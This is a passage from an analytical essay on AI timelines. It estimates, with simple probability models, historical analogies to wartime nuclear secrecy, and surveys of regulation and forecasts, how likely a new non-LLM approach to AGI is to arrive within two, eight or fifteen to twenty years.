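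Nuclear research in 1940 shows how much secrecy can slow competitors. That spring, Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret but eventually did so. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and gave up on it, a mistake that the American result might have corrected if it had been published. They tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

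But the silence itself alerted Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist. He noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942, as The New York Review of Books recounts from David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. The evidence was easy to find. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced the "voluntary censorship", and that *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it came out monthly instead of twice a month.

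Flerov was right, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw his letter. Soviet intelligence already had much better information. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says a spy passed on a British report of July 1941, which concluded that a bomb was feasible and estimated roughly how long it would take. The report reached Moscow in October, but nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Outsiders can have accurate information about a secret development for years without believing it enough to act.

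### From Q* to DeepSeek

The best recent example from AI is OpenAI's work on reasoning training. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI saw a project called Q* as a possible step towards AGI because it could solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. In July 2024 Reuters reported on the project again, now called Strawberry. When OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

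The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model that November, and in January 2025 it published a paper that explained how to train one and claimed performance comparable to o1's. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) says DeepSeek's model surpassed o1.

The release of o1 came just under ten months after the first report, and DeepSeek's paper came a little over four months later, fourteen months after the report. The method was hidden for longer than that, because work on it must have begun before anyone could leak it. Outsiders heard in 2023 that the project existed, saw in September 2024 that it worked, and could read a full recipe in 2025. A forecaster who took the rumours seriously could have started counting from the first report, almost ten months before the release.

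The last step was the fastest. Once OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, other companies knew the idea was worth a large investment. The bombing of Hiroshima had a similar effect on the Soviet project, which already had good physicists and good intelligence from spies but was still small in the summer of 1945.

### How long an AI company could hide an idea

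| Idea | Known in secret | Publicly available | Hidden for | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | Academics found it independently |
| The RSA algorithm | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | Academics found it independently |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | Academics found it independently |
| Withheld results on fission | 1940 | 1946 | 6 years | The war ended |
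| Reasoning training | 2023 or earlier | January 2025 | Over 14 months | A competitor published a method |

In all but the last case, national security gave people a strong reason to keep quiet. An AI company has less control over its staff. California does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, and although departing researchers aren't allowed to take documents, they will remember what worked. For this reason, a company seems more likely to keep a new approach secret for one to three years than for six or sixteen.

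A radical idea could stay secret for longer. Reasoning training combined techniques that many laboratories were already using, so several competitors were close behind. Fewer people would be close to discovering a new learning algorithm, just as few academics were close to discovering differential cryptanalysis in 1974. The table may also understate how long secrets last, because it can't include any that people are still keeping.

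If a company can hide a discovery, the missing idea may already exist. The Lindy estimate takes nine years without a new advance on the scale of the transformer as evidence that nobody has found one. But if every discovery stays hidden for H years, outsiders know only that nobody had found it H years ago, when the spell was *a* − H years old. The formula then gives a chance of H/a that someone has found it since. If only a share *q* of discoveries would stay hidden for that long, and the rest would come out at once,

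P(someone has already found it in secret) = q × H / a

If *a* is nine years, half of discoveries are hidden and the hidden period is fourteen months, the chance that a secret breakthrough already exists is about 6%. With a hidden period of three years, it is 17%. For an advance that would replace deep learning, *a* is 59 years, counted from the multi-layer perceptron, and the chance is 2.5% with the same three-year hidden period. These figures are no more reliable than the Lindy estimate itself, but they suggest that a secret breakthrough is a real possibility, though not the most likely explanation for the lack of a public one.

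### How much developers disclose now

Google published the transformer paper within months of the work, and the whole field benefited, but it might not publish such a paper today. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers under the new rules. A six-month embargo would not change a forecast much, but a paper that the company never approves could stay hidden for years.

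*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest measurement of openness, scored 13 companies on what each had disclosed about its main model, including the training data, computing power and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported these as the latest results in mid-October 2026.

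Part of the fall is due to changes in the method. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added companies, such as xAI, that disclose little. Most companies they had scored the year before also did worse, with OpenAI down 14 points and Meta down 29, but the new questions could account for some of that. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are stronger evidence. For example, AI21 Labs reported the amount of computation behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it is one of the most open companies on the list.

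The index covers models that companies already offer. A company could get a perfect score and still have a secret team working on a different learning algorithm, so a low average is better evidence of how much companies usually disclose than of what they have found.

*AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), Help Net Security's summary of Stanford's latest AI Index, reports that most notable models now come from industry. Developers most often release them through an interface that lets customers use them without having a copy, and rarely publish the training code.

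Companies also show what some models can do without releasing them. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians can judge the results, which are evidence that the model is capable. But a correct proof contains almost no information about how the model was trained to do mathematics, so outsiders cannot tell from the manuscripts whether it is a better-trained LLM or something more novel. A company with a non-prosaic system could release its results in the same way.

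### How ideas get out

Employees are probably the most important source of disclosure. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, and most of them founded or joined other AI companies. A researcher who knows that an approach works can save a new employer years of doubt without sharing any code. Companies try to keep such researchers with high pay. Szilard faced a similar problem in 1939 and 1940, with much less money to offer. He worried that young physicists would not give up publishing without compensation, and suggested a special fund to add to their salaries.

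Competitors who publish, as DeepSeek did, also strongly affect what outsiders can see. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best closed ones. That estimate applies when developers use roughly the same approach, and a competitor would need much longer to catch up with a learning algorithm it had never seen. None of the sixteen major open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data, so outsiders can't see everything about how even these models were made.

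A new approach would be harder to keep secret if the system kept learning after its release. People can run an LLM's weights without knowing how the developer trained them. But a system that learns from experience, as a person does, has to contain its learning algorithm, so anyone who obtained a working copy would also have the algorithm. Its developer would therefore have good reason to keep the software on its own machines and sell only access to it.

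University researchers still publish nearly everything, because their careers depend on it. If Byrnes is right that the new approach will come from this kind of open work, the key idea is more likely to be public but ignored than secret. This happened with backpropagation and, to a lesser extent, with diffusion models.

Even an expert can miss the importance of a published result. In June 1940, shortly before the censorship began, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported that they had made the element neptunium from uranium. This was the first step in making plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. According to Weart, they had not seen its connection to fission. That same year, after some hesitation, Rudolf Peierls published a paper on how to calculate the amount of uranium needed for an explosion. Holloway says in the interview that two Soviet physicists used it to work out that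 a bomb would need only about ten kilograms. Hardly anyone else did that calculation, although the paper was available to everybody.

An ignored paper affects a forecast differently from a secret project, because nobody is making hidden progress on the idea and all the work of developing it still lies ahead. If a company recognizes the paper's value and quietly starts work, the paper becomes the basis of a secret project. Outsiders could then read the idea but would not know that anyone had begun to build it.

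### What outsiders can watch

| Source | What it might reveal | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | A method that does well in small tests, or a productive group that stops publishing | Important papers can look minor, and many companies publish little anyway |
| Hiring | One company recruiting many specialists in an unusual subject | Job advertisements are vague, and some projects need only a few people |
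| Funding | A large investment by people who have seen a private demonstration | Investors also pay for a founder's reputation |
| Chip purchases and data centres | Preparations for a very large training run | LLMs need the same chips, and a small run would not show |
| Legal disclosures | Patents, court documents, investor filings and safety reports | Patent applications usually appear after 18 months, and a company can choose not to file one |

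Flerov's method of noticing who had stopped publishing works only if those people would otherwise have published. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company has found a new approach, and a 95% chance that it would be silent about its research if it had. If companies that have found nothing are silent 80% of the time, its silence raises the 5% only to about 6%. If they are silent only 10% of the time, its silence raises the 5% to 33%. American physicists in 1940 were like the second case, but AI start-ups today are more like the first. The silence of a company like Safe Superintelligence is therefore weak evidence of success, because it would probably be just as quiet if its research were going badly.

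A change in researchers' behaviour is more informative. If several researchers who had published steadily on one unusual algorithm all joined the same company and stopped publishing, the company most likely thought the algorithm was promising, though it could be wrong. Tracking many researchers by hand would be tedious, but AI agents can do some of the searching. Wan and colleagues used agents to find company disclosures and thought the agents helped, although they still had to check every item themselves.

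Outsiders can track money and chips more easily than ideas, and both are good indicators of large projects. But an approach that needed only a few dozen chips would not show up in a company's electricity use. It could run on machines the company had already bought for LLMs, or on rented ones.

### Rules that depend on training computation

Governments can demand information that the public cannot get, but the main laws cover models partly based on how much computation was used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines also use a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as a sign that a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose.

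California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would be exempt from those requirements, however large its models were.

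| Training run | Operations | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ | Compared with California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI | 2 × 10²² | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| A human lifetime at Carlsmith's central figure | 10²⁴ | 10% | 1% |
| A version of Byrnes's algorithm a thousand times less efficient | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 times | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times | 5 times |

Legislators chose computation because a developer can measure it before anyone has tested the model, and because larger deep-learning models have generally been more capable. That relationship might not hold for a new learning algorithm. If Byrnes is right, a system could surpass every human expert after a training run that used 1/500 of the computation needed to trigger the European presumption and 1/5,000 of that needed to meet the Californian definition. If Greenblatt is right that early versions will be very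 inefficient, the European rule might cover them, but the Californian one still might not. Developers could also run a thousand small trials without reaching California's threshold, because the law counts the training and later modification of each model separately.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold of 10²² operations, which cost about $14,000 on rented chips, would cover a very large number of ordinary research projects, and officials would struggle to pick out the one that mattered. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once the new approach is known, tens of thousands of people and organizations around the world will be able to train such a system. He thinks knowing where every giant data centre was and what it was running would help only slightly. He considers regulation of researchers who experiment with toy models too unlikely to be worth discussing.

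Neither law relies entirely on computation. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. California protects employees of the developers it covers if they report a catastrophic danger, and the largest of those developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But most of the European duties apply only when a company puts a model on the market, and the Californian ones apply only to developers whose models pass the threshold. Officials, like everyone else, would probably learn of a small, unreleased system only from a published paper, a leak or a former employee.

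## The answer for two, eight and fifteen to twenty years

Let L be all the development that follows the discovery, the build-out time and the capability gap together. Then

total time = D + L

L is uncertain by several years. Two years would require a build-out as quick as that of diffusion models, with hardly any gap after it. Four years allows about two years each for the build-out and the gap. Seven years allows for a build-out as slow as that of deep networks after AlexNet, followed by a short gap.

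### If the idea came out tomorrow

Quinn's thought experiment sets D to zero, so only L matters. An L of two years just fits the two-year window. An L of four years misses that window but easily fits the eight-year one. An L of seven years fits the eight-year window with a year left over, and Quinn's own ten-year limit with three. On any of these figures, a radical paper published tomorrow would come in time for people who mean eight years or more by "short".

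But L could be longer than seven years. The transformer's already is, unless today's LLMs count as transformative. With an L of ten years, a new approach would miss the eight-year window even if the paper appeared tomorrow. However, developers can close part of the capability gap while they are still building larger systems. The two stages would then overlap, so adding their lengths would overestimate L.

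### Starting the clock today

Counted from today, the window also has to cover the search. For a new approach to arrive within *w* years, someone has to find the idea within w − L years. Putting that into the Lindy formula, where *a* is the number of years since the last advance of the same size, gives

P(arrival within w years) = (w − L)/(a + w − L)

or zero if *w* is no greater than L. The table uses the ages that *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives for the transformer (9) and for deep learning (16).

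| Years from today | a = 9, L = 2 | a = 9, L = 7 | a = 16, L = 2 | a = 16, L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 40% | 10% | 27% | 6% |
| 15 | 59% | 47% | 45% | 33% |
| 20 | 67% | 59% | 53% | 45% |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. They have all the weaknesses of the Lindy formula and assume that exactly one idea is missing and that L is known. They are more useful for finding which input matters most.

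L matters most in the two-year window. If L is two years or more, the chance is zero whatever the value of *a*. Even if L is one year, the chance is only 10% for an advance like the transformer and 6% for one like deep learning.

L also matters more than *a* in the eight-year window, at least within the ranges in the table. Raising L from two years to seven lowers the probability by 30 percentage points when *a* is 9, while raising *a* from 9 to 16 lowers it by only 13 when L is two. At fifteen years, the two changes lower it by about the same amount. At twenty, the change in *a* lowers it by 14 points and the change in L by only 8. In general, a one-year error in L changes the probability more than a one-year error in *a* when the probability is below 50%, and less when it is above 50%.

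The range for *a* may be too narrow. If the new approach has to work without deep learning, *a* is 59, and with an L of two years the chance falls to 9% at eight years and 23% at twenty. If it needs two advances the size of the transformer, the figures are 16% and 44%. If it needs four, which roughly reproduces Benson-Tilsen's dates, they are 3% and 20%. On his dates, a fast build-out raises the chance very little, because most of the period passes before anyone can start building.

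A forecaster who can't choose a single L can average over several. Equal weights on two, four and seven years give an eight-year chance of 27% when *a* is 9. In the earlier illustration, which used round numbers, help from AI systems cuts L from five years to two and a half and the median search from nine years to 7.4. Together these changes raise the eight-year chance from 25% to 43%, mostly because L is shorter.

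### Competition from prosaic AI

A new approach can arrive within eight years and still arrive after prosaic AI. In the simplest model of the race, each route has a constant chance of arriving in any year. Suppose the median wait is six years for prosaic AI and 16 years for non-prosaic AI, which is also the sum of a nine-year search and seven years of development.

With a median of *m* years, the chance that a route has not arrived after *w* years is 2^(−w/m). Non-prosaic AI therefore has a 1 − 2^(−8/16), or 29%, chance of arriving within eight years. If the routes are independent, its chance of arriving within *w* years *and* before prosaic AI is

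6/(6 + 16) × (1 − 2^(−w/16 − w/6))

Non-prosaic AI has about a 20% chance of arriving first within eight years. This is its share of the combined yearly rate, 27%, multiplied by the 72% chance that at least one route has arrived by then. Prosaic AI has a 52% chance of arriving first in the same period, and there is a 28% chance that neither arrives.

A longer window raises a new approach's chance of arriving much more than its chance of arriving first. After twenty years, it has a 58% chance of having arrived but only a 26% chance of having arrived first, and the chance of arriving first can never exceed 27%.

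The pattern reverses when the prosaic median changes. Raising it from four years to 24 would increase non-prosaic AI's chance of coming first within eight years only from 16% to 26%, but would increase its chance of *ever* coming first from 20% to 60%. People who disagree strongly about LLMs can therefore roughly agree on how likely a new approach is to come first within eight years.

Constant rates give non-prosaic AI an 8% chance of arriving within two years, even though a seven-year development could not be finished by then. If the search instead follows the Lindy formula with *a* at 9 and L is fixed at seven years, the median is still 16 years, but the chance of arriving within eight years drops from 29% to 10%. The chance of arriving by then and also beating prosaic AI drops from 20% to about 4%. With L at two years, the chance of doing both is about 24%. The 20% figure is therefore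 much too high if development is slow.

### Why independence is doubtful

Both routes depend on many of the same investors, chips and people. A financial crash or a long interruption in the chip supply would delay both, though it would do less harm to a small group that needed little computing power. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, projects that growth in computing and labour will slow over time. Prosaic AI's yearly chance of success may therefore be highest in the next few years.

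Progress on LLMs could also speed up the search for their replacement. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers make three to five years of algorithmic progress in less than one. Some of the shortest forecasts rely on the same idea. Croxton's (2026) *‘I was seriously wrong’* reports that experts think superintelligence could come as early as 2027, with AI speeding up research in what might become a runaway loop. If such a loop started but LLMs still fell short, a new approach might soon follow.

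Competition for money has the opposite effect. If Alexander is right that the leading companies won't pursue new approaches until LLMs stop improving, the yearly chance of non-prosaic AI will be low while prosaic AI is improving and rise once that progress stalls.

It isn't clear which effect is stronger. The 20% chance that a non-prosaic approach comes first within eight years falls to 11% if the success of LLMs halves the non-prosaic rate, and rises to 34% if help from LLMs doubles that rate.

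Alexander goes further and argues that a new approach will most likely begin where LLMs stop working and then progress at the same rate. If he is right, the two routes should not have separate timelines, and extrapolating from LLMs would give about the right date even if LLMs never reached AGI. This is plausible for a transformer replacement that learns from the same data on the same chips, but much less plausible for brain-like AGI, which might be less capable than LLMs for years and then overtake them very quickly.

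### What current forecasts measure

The best-known forecasts of AGI don't say how much probability belongs to each route, and they also disagree about what has to arrive.

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give it up. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is much closer to transformative capability. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In the August update, the project made its forecasts explicitly conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any government intervention to slow AI down.

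The August update uses three methods to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. They extrapolate the length of the tasks AI can do, the leading company's revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo has a simple version of the last method. He thinks AI now makes the companies' programmers twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Starting from a speed-up of only 1.04 times, the low end of METR's measurements, would add about two years.

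All three methods start from trends in today's systems, so they mostly forecast prosaic AI. If LLMs were a dead end, those trends would flatten, and the methods do not model whatever approach came next.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting events. Its demanding definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. Without that condition, the expert figures come to roughly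 a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The forecasting platform Metaculus instead defines general AI as a single software system that passes a fixed set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, according to the copy of the question in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*. The definition doesn't specify how the system must work. The "weakly general" version is easier. Its tests include the mathematics part of a college entrance test and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, according to The Decoder.

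Two other forecasts do cover the method. On Metaculus, the median of 267 answers to Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* was 95%, though that figure seems to date from late 2024. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in early 2026. A hybrid counts as a transformer there only if attention does more than half the work of combining information from different parts of the input. The Manifold market seems to have had little trading, so the exact number means little.

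| Forecast | What has to arrive | Condition | Answer | Separates the routes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI better than strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | Median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065 | No |
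| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | Median September 2027 | No |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI | None | Median November 2030, quartiles March 2028 and October 2036 | No |
| Barnett | First AGI uses deep learning | AGI arrives | 95% | Yes, on a strict definition |
| Manifold | First AGI is a transformer | AGI arrives before 2049 | 44% | Yes, on a loose definition |

Judging by the last two rows, forecasters put about 5% on something other than deep learning and a little over half on something other than a transformer. In the constant-rate model, with prosaic AI's median still at six years, non-prosaic AI's median is 114 years if it has a 5% chance of ever coming first, and less than five years if it has a 56% chance.

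If Barnett's figure held at every Metaculus date, so that other methods always had 5% of the probability, the chance of a first AGI without deep learning by October 2036 would be just under 4%. The actual chance is probably lower, because a method that nobody has yet made to work is more likely to produce the first AGI late than early. There is also a little direct evidence for the shortest window. In late 2025, Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art for language* (2020) listed a related question on which 19 forecasters gave transformers a 98% chance of still leading most language benchmarks in January 2027.

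### How far to trust the dates

The forecast dates move a lot. In August 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was July 2032. By October 2026, it had shifted earlier by twenty months. In June 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 2028, and by October it had shifted earlier by about ten months.

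The answers aren't always consistent either. Metaculus users expect 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, which would put superintelligence around January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Different people answered these questions, and medians don't add exactly, but the mismatch is a reason not to read much into a particular month.

Models have a similar problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, while the AI Futures Project's model uses 33. It criticizes the larger model because changing one parameter, which determines whether the growth in task length accelerates, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

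Recent experience suggests that many forecasts have predicted AI progress too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. For example, experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

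But forecasters have also been too early. The Decoder once reported a Metaculus median of January 2026 for weakly general AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that people chosen for their skill at predicting current events may not be good at predicting radically new ones decades ahead.

Todd's evidence is also almost entirely about LLMs, so it is a reason to expect prosaic AI sooner and to think a new approach is less likely to come first. Nobody has a comparable record for predictions about new approaches, because so few of those approaches have succeeded.

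### Secret work and a later end point

All the calculations so far assume that nobody has found the idea yet. Suppose instead that every discovery stays hidden for H years while development continues at full speed. Someone may then have found the idea at any time in the last H years, and the formula becomes

P(arrival within w years) = (w − L + H)/(a + w − L)

as long as w − L + H is positive and H is no greater than L.

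A later end point has the opposite effect. If a forecaster asks when a new approach will have transformed the economy, L must also include the years of adoption. The next table applies both changes to an advance like the transformer (*a* = 9). Each cell gives the figure for an L of two years, then the figure for an L of seven.

| Assumption | 2 years | 8 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
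| Capability, no secrecy | 0% / 0% | 40% / 10% | 59% / 47% | 67% / 59% |
| Capability, all discoveries hidden for two years | 22% / 0% | 53% / 30% | 68% / 59% | 74% / 68% |
| Wide economic effect five years after capability | 0% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 47% / 25% | 59% / 47% |
| Wide economic effect ten years after capability | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 25% / 0% | 47% / 25% |

Secrecy matters most in the short windows. If L is two years or more, a new approach can arrive within two years only if somebody is already working on it. The 22% is close to an upper limit for a two-year secret, because it applies only if development is very fast and companies hide every discovery. If they hid only half of their discoveries, the figure would be about half as large, and it would fall further if secrecy slowed the work.

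The adoption time is even less certain. L. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) asserts that the effects of AI already in use would take more than a decade to work through institutions and labour markets, even if all progress stopped today. Metaculus users expect faster change after AGI. Their median forecasts for five years afterwards are world economic growth of 7.4% a year, more than twice the recent rate, and a US employment-to-population ratio of only about 40%, down from around 60%. Only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the employment question.

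Wide economic effects might also come before strictly defined AGI. On average, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have had an impact at least comparable to agriculture's, which is more than the roughly 20% they give to AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many of the experts seem to expect very large effects from systems that fall short of the panel's definition of AGI. If LLMs have already led firms to reorganize around AI by the time a new approach arrives, firms could adopt it in much less than five years. Otherwise, a new approach could transform the economy within eight years only if someone found the idea in the next year and developed it in two.
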